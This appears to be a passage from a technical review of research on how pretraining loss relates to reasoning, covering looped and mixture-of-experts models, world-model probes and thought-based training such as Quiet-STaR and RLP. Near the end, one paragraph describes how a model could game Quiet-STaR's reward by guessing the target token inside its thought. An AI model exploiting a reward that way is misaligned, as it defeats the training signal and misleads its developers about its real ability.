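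| Layers | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Mathematics problems | Artificial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 different | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12, run once | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4, run once | 10.12 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

The model with four layers run six times has a loss 0.17 nats higher than the model with 24 different layers, a difference about as large as Chinchilla's entire estimated excess loss. Across the sizes tested, looping closed 34 to 48 per cent of the perplexity gap between a shallow model and the 24-layer one, and 37 to 58 per cent of the gap on closed-book questions. But on the artificial tasks, the looped models did better than the 24-layer model at every size.

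These models differ in loss, so Saunshi and colleagues also plotted scores against loss at successive checkpoints and fitted a straight line for each model. On closed-book questions, which test factual recall, looped and ordinary models with the same loss scored about the same. On open-book questions and mathematics problems, the looped models scored higher at the same loss. Part of this comparison extends the lines beyond the measured points.

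In a further experiment that avoids that difficulty, Saunshi and colleagues trained the 24-layer model with an added penalty that made its successive blocks of four layers nearly identical. The architecture, data, number of parameters and computation per token stayed the same. Perplexity barely changed, from 7.40 to 7.38, but the mathematics score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 per cent and the score on the artificial tasks from 47.5 to 57.2 per cent. Closed-book accuracy also rose slightly. A weaker penalty improved the mathematics score but lowered the score on the artificial tasks to 42.5 per cent, so scores do not simply rise as the blocks become more alike.

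This is the cleanest evidence that loss does not determine ability, but the abilities tested are modest. A variable assignment problem takes one act of recall if it has no chain and two if the chain has a single link. The values never change, so a model doesn't have to update anything. Some of the mathematics problems probably do require updating, as when someone gives away some of their apples. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can in principle carry out the steps of a written chain of reasoning internally, but they consider it an open question why looping favours reasoning in ordinary training.

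### Whether looped models must predict worse

If better reasoning always required higher loss, pretraining for low loss would work against reasoning. Later studies confirm that looped models, which reuse their layers, have higher loss than unlooped models given equal computation. *CHASE* (2026) compares looped models with 24-layer unlooped models that use the same computation, in both transformer and Mamba-2 architectures. The 24-layer models had the best perplexity, but the looped models were competitive on other tests and sometimes did better.

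*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) measures the cost with an extended scaling law:

L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^−α + B × D^−β.

N_rec is the number of parameters in the repeated layers, N_once is the number in the rest of the model, and r is the number of passes. The measured value of φ is between 0, which would mean that repetition does not help at all, and 1, which would mean that running a layer four times lowers the loss as much as having four different layers. A model with 410 million parameters that runs its repeated layers four times has about the same loss as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

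A looped model can nevertheless beat an ordinary one of the same size on both loss and reasoning. *LoopMTP* (Shomali, Frey and colleagues, August 2026) describes a model with 260 million parameters that runs all twelve of its layers several times. During training, each pass after the first learns to predict a token one step further ahead, which keeps the passes from repeating the same work. The model also combines the results of all the passes instead of using only the last.

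With nine passes, the model had a perplexity of 18.86 on educational web pages, compared with 21.08 for a slightly larger ordinary model. Its average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 46.3 to 50.0 per cent. When Shomali and colleagues trained only on mathematical text, a version with 15 passes solved 19.0 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 7.1 per cent for the ordinary model.

However, training the nine-pass model took seven times as much computation as training the ordinary one. Shomali and colleagues calculate that 15 passes would take nearly twelve times as much. An ordinary model given that much computation could be larger or train for longer. Each mathematical version was also trained only once, and it is unclear why the scores dipped at 11 and 13 passes.

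The higher loss therefore seems to come from having fewer parameters to store facts and phrases, rather than from reasoning itself. The 24-layer model with nearly repeating blocks kept all of its parameters and reasoned better without an increase in perplexity. None of these studies found a fully looped model with lower loss than an ordinary model using the same computation.

### Adding storage without adding computation

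Mixture-of-experts models make the opposite change. They divide parts of each layer into many separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Developers can then add experts, and therefore parameters, without increasing the number of experts that process each token. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and many other large models use this design.

Extra experts can lower the loss because much of prediction is looking things up. Suppose the router learns to send names from football reports to one expert and legal phrases to another. Each expert can then store details that would otherwise compete for the same parameters, and retrieving a detail takes no more steps than before. But a longer chain of inference needs more steps, which extra experts don't provide.

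Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, tested how this affects reasoning. They trained 16-layer models of three widths on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them from mathematical text. Depending on the model, each layer had 8 to 256 experts and used 2 to 16 of them for each token.

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model, with nothing else changed, steadily lowered the loss on both training text and held-out text. Scores also kept improving on TriviaQA, a closed-book trivia test, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. On the mathematics test GSM8K and a harder variant of it, scores improved only up to a point, then levelled off or got worse even as further experts continued to lower the loss.

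All-or-nothing scoring of answers does not explain this. Nakamura and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the correct answers to the mathematics problems, and it fell at first and then rose. So the models got worse at predicting these answers while their average loss on ordinary text fell. Du and colleagues had found that GSM8K scores rise as loss falls below a threshold, but the loss of their models fell because they were trained longer or made larger in all respects. A model whose loss falls only because it has more storage can depart from this pattern.

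At the same training loss, models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. When Nakamura and colleagues held the computation per token fixed, increasing the total number of experts always helped with trivia and HellaSwag. It helped with mathematics only when the computation per token was small, and models with fewer total experts did better when it was larger.

They repeated the experiment with models trained mainly on Python code and found the same pattern on two programming tests. In mathematics, changing the learning rate or the parameters' starting values could also change reasoning scores without a matching change in loss, so the effect is not limited to experts.

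Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning needs more computation per token, which having more experts to choose from does not provide, and that each expert gets too little training data. If the router picks two experts per token and divides the work evenly, each expert processes about 31 billion of the 125 billion training tokens when there are 8 experts, but less than 1 billion when there are 256. The smaller amount may be enough to store facts but too little to learn a general procedure. Mathematics scores were best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of all the experts, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text.

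If shortage of data is the main cause, the best number of experts should rise with more training text. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they trained all their models on the same 125 billion tokens. The result is so far a warning about one way of lowering the loss, but it doesn't show that large mixture-of-experts models reason badly.

This result supports Karpathy's claim that much of compression is memorization. Models learn rare facts late, and here added storage kept lowering the loss after it had stopped improving performance on mathematics. How far storage alone could lower the loss is unknown, because none of these models came close to the lowest possible loss.

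### What the benchmarks measure

All of these comparisons depend on labelling tests as measures of reasoning or of memory, and those labels are doubtful. In the mixture-of-experts experiments, scores on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose how an everyday scene continues, behaved like trivia scores, even though the task might seem to require picturing the scene. A model may be able to recognise the right ending because its wording resembles text it has seen many times.

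Mathematics problems have the same weakness. In the problem "Tom has 9 apples and gives away 4. How many are left?", the words "gives away" and "left" are enough to suggest subtraction. The calculator in the stacking experiments makes this shortcut more useful, because the model only has to choose the numbers and the operation. If a benchmark shares its phrasing with the training data, a model can raise its score by learning that phrasing.

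Tasks that use nonsense words or random variable assignments are less vulnerable to overlap with the training data, since their answers appear nowhere in it. The stacked and looped models did well on these tasks too, so overlap probably does not explain all of their advantage. But these tasks are also the closest to pure recall. A convincing test would combine unfamiliar wording with a situation that changes as the text goes on.

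### Reinforcement learning and coverage

After pretraining, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. This makes it even harder to relate pretraining loss to the skill of the systems people use, because pretraining loss alone can't account for a deployed system's success on a hard problem.

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning after pretraining would remove the disadvantage of having too many experts. They trained their models on GSM8K problems with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. In a separate test without this training, they took the most common of 128 answers to each problem. Both methods generally raised scores, but neither removed the disadvantage left by pretraining, at least in these small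 models on a single set of problems.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why loss can mispredict the success of these later methods. Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one, and sampling many answers helps only if at least one is right. Both methods therefore need coverage, which depends on how much probability the pretrained model puts on good answers. Cross-entropy can be a poor measure of coverage because a few extremely unlikely answers can dominate it.

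An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose each problem has a single correct answer, written in one way.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.001 on every problem | 0.5 on nine problems in ten, 10^−40 on the tenth |
| Average loss per answer | 6.9 nats | 9.8 nats |
| Problems solved at least once in 128 attempts | 12% | 90% |

Model A has the lower loss, but Model B produces far more correct answers for reinforcement learning to use. A probability of 10^−40 is not unusual for a long answer, since a 100-token answer with an average loss of 0.92 nats per token has about that probability. *The Coverage Principle* also argues that next-token training tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can improve with less data than cross-entropy needs. Pretraining can therefore prepare a model well for later training even when its loss poorly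 predicts how well. A memorised solution raises coverage as much as one the model works out, so good coverage is not evidence of a world model.

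## Tests in artificial worlds where the hidden state is known

Benchmark scores don't show whether a model tracks the situation a text describes, because nobody has a complete record of that situation. When the text consists of moves in a board game or directions on a street map, researchers can compute the hidden state after every token. They can then check whether a model represents that state and whether the representation improves as the loss falls. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the state from the model's internal values.

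### Othello and small programs

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the best-known example, OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts the next move in transcripts of Othello. In this game, played on an 8-by-8 board, a new disc flips any enemy discs it encloses in a line. The transcripts give only the square of each move, not the board or the rules, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. Probes could nevertheless recover the board from the model's internal values, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match.

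The training data explain much of this success. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that the games consist of moves chosen uniformly at random from the legal ones. If ten moves are legal, the lowest possible loss is log 10, or 2.30 nats. A model that wrongly counts two more moves as legal and spreads its probability evenly over all twelve has a loss of 2.48 nats. Knowledge of strategy or popular openings can't lower this loss, because the moves are random. To get close to the lowest possible loss, a model has to know which moves are legal, and that depends on the state of the board.

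Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tracked loss and latent state during training. The training programs steer a robot that can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers on an 8-by-8 grid. Each training text shows five pairs of grids, followed by a program of six to ten instructions that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The states in between never appear in the text. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens and regularly had it write programs for new pairs of grids.

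| Part of training | Perplexity on the original programs | Variety of programs written | Programs that work | Probe's accuracy on the robot's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | flat from about 20% of training | low | about 10% | erratic |
| 50 to 75% | falls sharply | rises sharply | 10% to 25% | reaches its lowest point |
| 75 to 100% | keeps falling at the same rate | steady | 25% to 92% | rises steadily |

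Perplexity over all tokens, including the grids, fell throughout training. The model lowered its loss for half of training before it wrote varied, program-like text, and at one point in that period it answered every request with nine instructions to pick up a marker. It learned what the instructions do only in the second half.

Perplexity on the programs fell at about the same rate in the last two quarters of training, but the share of working programs rose by 15 percentage points in the third quarter and 67 in the fourth. This fits Branwen's argument, which predicts that late reductions in loss bring more competence than earlier reductions of similar size. However, even here the loss on the programs is an imperfect measure of competence, because several programs can do the same job. The model's programs became shorter on average than the originals as more of them worked.

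The probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. By the end of training their accuracy was between 63 and 82 per cent, depending on how flexible the probe was. A flexible probe might work out the robot's position by itself from a list of instructions stored in the model. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, for example by swapping left and right turns, and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the same internal values. If the model stored only a list, the new probes should have done equally well. Their accuracy was 2 to 6 percentage points lower with the turns swapped, and 6 to 12 points lower with a more thorough change. The model therefore represents something about the real effects of the instructions, but the test can't show how much the probe still works out by itself.

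### Legal turns without a coherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gives a start, a destination and the sequence of turns between them, such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with varying traffic, and a third from random walks. Each model's top guess was a legal turn nearly 100 per cent of the time.

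Vafa and colleagues then used two tests of whether the model had learned the street map. A model that has learned it should accept the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, which they call compression. When two routes end in different states, the model should accept some continuations after one but not the other, which they call distinction. They also forced the taxis to take detours and measured how often the complete route was valid.

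| Training routes | Compression (best: 1) | Distinction, recall (best: 1) | Valid routes, random detour at 1% of turns | Valid routes, random detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

When they drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

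A model can nearly always make legal predictions without any latent state. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model has the lowest possible loss until the first column fills.

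Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model that accepts exactly the legal tokens in every state has recovered the whole system of states. A model with zero excess loss on random walks would meet this condition, since every legal turn sometimes occurs. A model with zero excess loss on shortest routes need not meet it, because it gives no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination and never has to predict what follows one. The lowest possible loss on such data therefore doesn't require the full map. The legal-turn test is also much easier to pass than a test of loss, since it checks only whether the model's most likely turn is legal.

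Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion about the random-walk model. They averaged the model's internal values at each intersection to get a distinctive pattern, which identified the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they replaced one intersection's pattern with another's, the model usually chose the turn that was right for the new location. They trace most of the illegal turns to moments when the model no longer represents the taxi's position correctly, especially late in a long route when the destination is still far away. Reinforcing the pattern for the correct position raised the share of long test routes with no illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The model therefore has a good internal map but sometimes uses the wrong position on it, so a bad map drawn from its outputs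 doesn't prove that the internal map is bad.

For the two models trained on shortest routes, the same method reliably identified only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. In the first model, a separately trained probe located the taxi much more often, but changing what the probe read had less effect on the next turn. The kind of route seems to matter most. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the model with varying traffic processed 8.4 billion tokens and the random-walk model only 4.7 billion.

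Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller random-walk model and measured what it had learned at each stage.

| Training step | Intersections with exactly the right legal turns | Intersections reliably identified | Next intersection correctly decoded after a turn | Long routes without an illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 87% | 9% | 21% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 71% | 59% | 49% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 98% | 75% | 87% |
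| 300,000 | 99% | 99.6% | 83% | 95% |

These measures suggest that the model first groups intersections that allow the same turns and later learns to tell them apart. None of them is the loss, but this order makes sense for a model that minimises loss, because knowing the group is enough to rule out illegal choices for the next turn, while the exact intersection matters mainly for later turns.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

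A model could also predict well from a latent state that differs from the one researchers have in mind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted their positions accurately even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force of gravity on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's law and varied between samples of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear.

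Part of the reason lies in the simulation, which left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows a fixed ellipse. Kepler's laws predict such orbits without using force, and a model can do the same if it infers the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it, which are also latent state. Low loss on orbits therefore seems to require inferring some latent state, but it doesn't have to be the state that Newton's laws use.

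Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained models on a few labelled games, and looked at how the models labelled the rest. The models tended to label two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Like the taxi model early in training, they seemed to group states by what could happen next.

### A token that training never learns

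The taxi and orbit models at least learned to predict their data. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, constructed a task in which ordinary training fails to do even that. The model reads a shuffled list of links between numbered points, then a start and a goal, and must write out the path between them. In this small example, two arms lead away from the start, point 7:

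- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 2 → 8

If the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. The 7 only repeats the start. During training, a model predicts each later token given the correct earlier ones, even if it would have written different ones itself.

| Token to predict | Path supplied so far | Easiest way to predict it | Loss once the model uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | trace the path back from 8 | 0.69 nats |
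| 2 | 7, 5 | find the link that starts at 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 7, 5, 2 | find the link that starts at 2 | 0 |

A model can predict the last two tokens by associative recall alone, which it learns quickly. Recall isn't enough to choose the first token, because two links start at 7. To choose correctly, the model has to work backward from 8, finding the link from 2 to 8 and then the link from 5 to 2.

The model can't easily learn this procedure one step at a time, because getting only one look-up right still leads to an arbitrary number and doesn't lower the loss. With ten possible operations for each step, a two-step search has 100 combinations, and a ten-step search has ten billion. The model could have learned the steps separately from the later tokens, since predicting the 2 by working backwards from the goal takes only one look-up. But once the model predicts the 2 from the 5 before it, that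 token has almost no loss left and so provides almost no training signal for learning the look-up.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different numbers. The models eventually got every training graph right, but on new graphs they chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about 20 per cent of the time. When given a wrong first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, which confirms that they used the shortcut. Models trained on the path written backwards solved the task, because each point on the way back has only one link leading to it. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs.

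This is direct evidence against the premise that training finds the reasoning. The models could represent a correct procedure, and only that procedure could remove the remaining loss on new graphs, but training produced memorised answers instead. However, the task is unusually hard to learn, because all the graphs in an experiment had arms of the same length and the models had no short cases from which to learn the first steps. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, the model learned short expressions before long ones.

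Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories. An author may invent a character's secret before writing the quarrel it causes, but reveal the secret only after the quarrel. A model given both the quarrel and the secret can easily predict how the story ends, so it may never learn to plan the secret in advance. They acknowledge that their conjecture is hard to test.

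### How later tokens shape earlier representations

A rare token can have a large effect on training if partial progress lowers its loss. The gradient is the change to a model's parameters that would reduce the loss fastest. Its pull on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus that token's probability, so it is 86 times stronger for a token with a probability of 14 per cent, as in the earlier calculation for rare reasoning tokens, than for one with a probability of 99 per cent. The gradient also passes back through attention to the earlier tokens the model used for its prediction, and can change how the model represents them.

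Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, developed a way to measure this effect. For any position in a text, they split the gradient into a sum of three parts. The direct part comes from using the representation at that position to predict the next token. The pre-cached part comes from using it to predict later tokens. The shared part comes from everything else. It matters because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so what it learns for one position affects the others.

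They separated the parts of the gradient by blocking particular paths through the network when calculating it. To find where a feature came from, they trained a model, located the feature with a probe, and repeated the training with the same starting values and data. At each step of the repeated training, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form.

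Researchers studying OthelloGPT compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that do not. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the total influence of each part. A positive value means that the part helped form the square's representation.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
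| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part had no clear effect on how the model represented squares that were irrelevant to the next move, but the other two parts still led it to represent them. A disc that doesn't matter now may decide which moves are legal ten moves later. Once the model has learned to track a square for positions where it matters, the same parameters also track it in positions where it doesn't. The irrelevant squares were harder to recover with probes, particularly in the deeper layers. This helps explain why probes find most of the board while Vafa and colleagues found that the models confuse different boards that have the same legal moves.

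Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, with and without the pre-cached part of the gradient. Blocking it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats per token but hardly affected how well probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical relations. The models can therefore learn simple syntax without the training signal from later tokens. The loss of associative recall, rather than of a world model, could account for much of the 0.76-nat difference, because even associative recall takes two layers of attention, one of which has to prepare information for the other.

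The researchers could not repeat the training of Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, so they removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that affected almost only the next prediction, or almost only later ones, were unusually often related to code and other formal text. The features that mattered most for later predictions were not the most useful for guessing upcoming tokens, so pre-caching doesn't imply that a model plans what comes next.

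### From games to ordinary text

Every move in an OthelloGPT transcript depends on the board, so a model that ignores the board has a high loss. In ordinary text, a model can predict most tokens without tracking the situation the text describes. This difference is less decisive than it seems, because the gradient study found that tokens that depend on the situation can shape the representation of many others. But those tokens still have to be common enough for a model of a given size to learn from them, as Huang and colleagues found with rare tasks.

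Human choices also make text easier to predict with shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues compared OthelloGPT, trained on random games, with a model trained on championship games. Both did well on legal moves and on probes for the board, but only OthelloGPT did well on compression and distinction. When they forced unexpected moves, OthelloGPT still played almost perfectly legal games, while the championship model failed at once. Strong players avoid most legal moves, just as taxis on the shortest route avoid most streets, so a model can predict their moves partly from their habits. Writers have habits too, so ordinary text probably resembles championship games more than random ones.

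Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, so its compression score was only 0.21. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The result still shows that a language model can solve such puzzles without treating equivalent descriptions of a situation as equivalent.

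Artificial worlds are also far simpler than the ones people write about. Beckmann and colleagues point out that theirs has a fixed number of states and no chance events. A story can introduce a new person or object in any sentence, and it leaves most of the situation unstated.

None of these experiments varied how many tokens depend on the hidden state while keeping the world the same. Huang and colleagues came closest with their comparison task, but its hidden order never changes. Mixing Othello transcripts into ordinary text at different rates would show how rare tokens that depend on the board can become before a model of a given size fails to learn it.

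## How much loss explicit reasoning removes

Researchers can let a model write out some reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text, then measure how far the loss falls and on which tokens. This is the most direct way to measure how much loss reasoning could remove.

### The measurement and its control

Researchers usually call this piece of reasoning a thought. The model writes it from the preceding text alone, so it contains no new information about the next token. As Zelikman, Harik and colleagues note in *Quiet-STaR* (2024), a model that already predicted text perfectly would gain nothing from thoughts. So if thoughts lower the average loss on text outside the training data, they must be reducing the excess loss. The same model's excess loss without thoughts is therefore at least as large as this reduction, which can be calculated without estimating the irreducible loss.

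However, the loss could fall for reasons other than reasoning. Each token of a thought gives the model another pass through its layers, and this extra computation might help even if the thought were nonsense. The natural control is a model that has trained on the same text and gets the same number of extra tokens with no useful content, such as a row of dots. The gain then splits into two parts:

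total gain = (ordinary loss − loss after dots) + (loss after dots − loss after a thought).

Only the difference in loss between dots and a thought can be due to what the thought contains. The dots are an imperfect control, because a model can process them all at once, whereas each token of a thought depends on the tokens before it. A thought therefore allows more sequential steps for the same amount of computation. Looped models also add sequential steps, but without words, so they would make a useful second control.

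### Quiet-STaR step by step

Zelikman and colleagues took Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on 256-token passages from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical and technical web pages. After every token, the model wrote a short thought between two learned markers. In one version, each thought was 12 tokens long. The model wrote the thoughts for all positions in parallel, and each thought could use only its own earlier tokens and the text before it.

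The model then predicts the next token both with and without the thought. A small added network calculates a weight w from the model's internal values in the two cases and combines the scores that the model gives each possible token:

combined score = w × score with the thought + (1 − w) × score without it.

The added network lets the model ignore a useless thought. At first nearly all thoughts make the model's predictions worse, because it was not trained on text interrupted in this way. When Zelikman and colleagues removed the network and used only the prediction after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its test scores did not improve.

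Finally, training rewards the thoughts that help. The model writes at least two thoughts at each position, and the reward for each one is

reward = log p − log (average p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the next few tokens of the real text after that thought. Suppose p is 0.02 after one thought and 0.01 after another. The average is 0.015, so the rewards are 0.29 and −0.41. Training makes the better thought more likely. Zelikman and colleagues ignored negative rewards, which made training more stable. They scored several tokens at once so that the reward would depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what follows.

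The tests were GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. The model had to answer without writing out a visible solution.

| Further training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |
| Quiet-STaR on C4, a general web collection | 8.1% | 42.6% |

Longer thoughts led to larger gains. The thoughts also helped when the model wrote out its solutions. On 128 GSM8K problems, the most common of eight answers was right 47.7 per cent of the time with thoughts and 40.6 per cent without.

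Zelikman and colleagues also trained Mistral on the same text without thoughts, which controls for the extra training but not for the extra computation. To address the computation, they rely on results from Goyal and colleagues, who gave a different model a learned "pause" token. Fine-tuning with pauses raised that model's CommonsenseQA score only from 26.9 to 28.8 per cent and lowered its GSM8K score. This suggests the content of the thoughts matters, but a single pause adds much less computation than a 12-token thought. A fair comparison would give Mistral 12 pauses at each position.

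### Where the gain falls

Thoughts barely improved the model's predictions on average. They had no effect on most tokens but substantially improved predictions for a small fraction of the difficult ones. This fits the view that few tokens require reasoning and that ordinary prediction doesn't remove all of their loss. As the earlier calculation for rare reasoning tokens suggested, an ability can improve noticeably while average loss hardly changes.

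Some of the concentration of gains on difficult tokens would appear even if thoughts were useless. If two equally good models make different mistakes, the second will do better on average on the tokens where the first has a high loss, because those tokens were chosen for the first model's mistakes. If Zelikman and colleagues judged difficulty by the model's loss without thoughts, as seems likely, the same effect would exaggerate the gain on difficult tokens. Sorting tokens by the average of the two losses, as Hang and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

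The average gain may be small because reasoning can remove little of the loss on ordinary text, or because a dozen tokens are too few for the reasoning that would remove more. The measured reduction is only a minimum, so better thoughts might reduce the loss much further.

### Rewarding correct guesses

Later researchers allowed much longer thoughts. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already write long solutions to problems. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They first used a smaller model to measure the entropy of its own predictions at each position, and discarded the positions where entropy was low, because many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning.

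At each remaining position, the model writes eight thoughts, each ending in a guess about what comes next. A guess earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* reports how often the guesses were right on 200 held-out samples, at positions above each of three entropy thresholds.

| Model and method | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
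|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training, ordinary prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Before this training, with a thought | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After this training, with a thought | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Before this training, letting the model reason made its predictions far worse, even though it was good at reasoning about problems. Predicting the next token of a document is an unfamiliar task for such a model. The wording of the request also matters, and in a separate test of seven wordings, accuracy ranged from 3 to 6 per cent. Asking a capable model to think first, without training it to do so for this task, would therefore be a poor way to measure how much reasoning can help.

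After training, writing out thoughts before each guess raised accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, making the model about as accurate as a related 32-billion-parameter model using ordinary prediction. But the smaller model could use far more computation per guess, since it could write up to about 8,000 tokens first, while the larger model needs only a little more than twice the computation per token.

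It is unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning. The ordinary predictions in the table come from models without the further training on competition problems, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with how such solutions are written. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out, the same procedure without the thought would be close to ordinary pretraining, so it would be a suitable control. Dong and colleagues trained their model in the ordinary way on the same text, but they report only its score on a separate set of mathematics questions. That score fell from 51.2 to 10.7 per cent, while their method raised it to 56.3. Ordinary training evidently damaged the model's ability to write solutions, so it is a weak baseline.

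Accuracy also can't be converted into loss. Any model that guesses the result of a fair coin toss is right half the time, but a model that is certain of heads has infinite loss whenever the coin lands tails. A reward for correct guesses doesn't penalize this overconfidence, so loss could rise while accuracy improves.

Dong and colleagues chose this reward because they think a model can exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by putting the target token into its thought. The model can't see the target, but it can guess, and a correct guess makes the real text look very predictable. Wrong guesses should lower the reward by at least as much on average, but Quiet-STaR ignores negative rewards, so wrong guesses go unpenalized.

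### Rewarding the fall in loss

The method closest to a direct measurement of loss is RLP, short for reinforcement learning pre-training. In *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), the reward for a thought is

reward = log (probability of the real token with the thought) − log (probability without it).

The probability without the thought comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the copy's loss minus the loss after a thought, so training maximises the loss that reasoning removes. To save computation, Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to one randomly chosen token per document, with 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each.

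The main RLP experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over mathematics and science tests, which the models took after further training on a collection of reasoning problems.

| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.2% |
| Ordinary | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Ordinary, with about the same computation as RLP | 6 billion | 38.0% |
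| RLP | 170 million | 43.4% |

The 6-billion-token run is a strict control for training computation because it counts each token of a thought as if the model had trained on it, although writing a token takes only about a third as much computation as training on one. But it doesn't control for computation during prediction, since neither model in this comparison used filler tokens.

RLP worked nearly as well with question-and-answer pairs from web pages, reaching 42.1 per cent. It also raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 60.7 to 65.0 per cent, and that of a 12-billion-parameter model from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent. The 12-billion-parameter model's lead over the version without RLP shrank from 18.5 percentage points to 2.8 after both received the usual later training on worked solutions and problems with checkable answers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains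 as compounding, but the smaller lead suggests that much of the initial gain came from habits of writing out solutions, which ordinary later training also teaches.

The effect of limiting the length of thoughts in training supports this interpretation. With a limit of 64 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests fell from 36 per cent before RLP to 1 per cent. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it rose to 48 per cent. The short limit probably taught the model to stop before it had solved anything. Test scores are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much loss the thoughts remove.

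Hatamizadeh and colleagues also report the loss itself, in nats per token.

| Text | Before RLP | After RLP | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 1.77 | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| Nemotron-CrossThink (reasoning problems) | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

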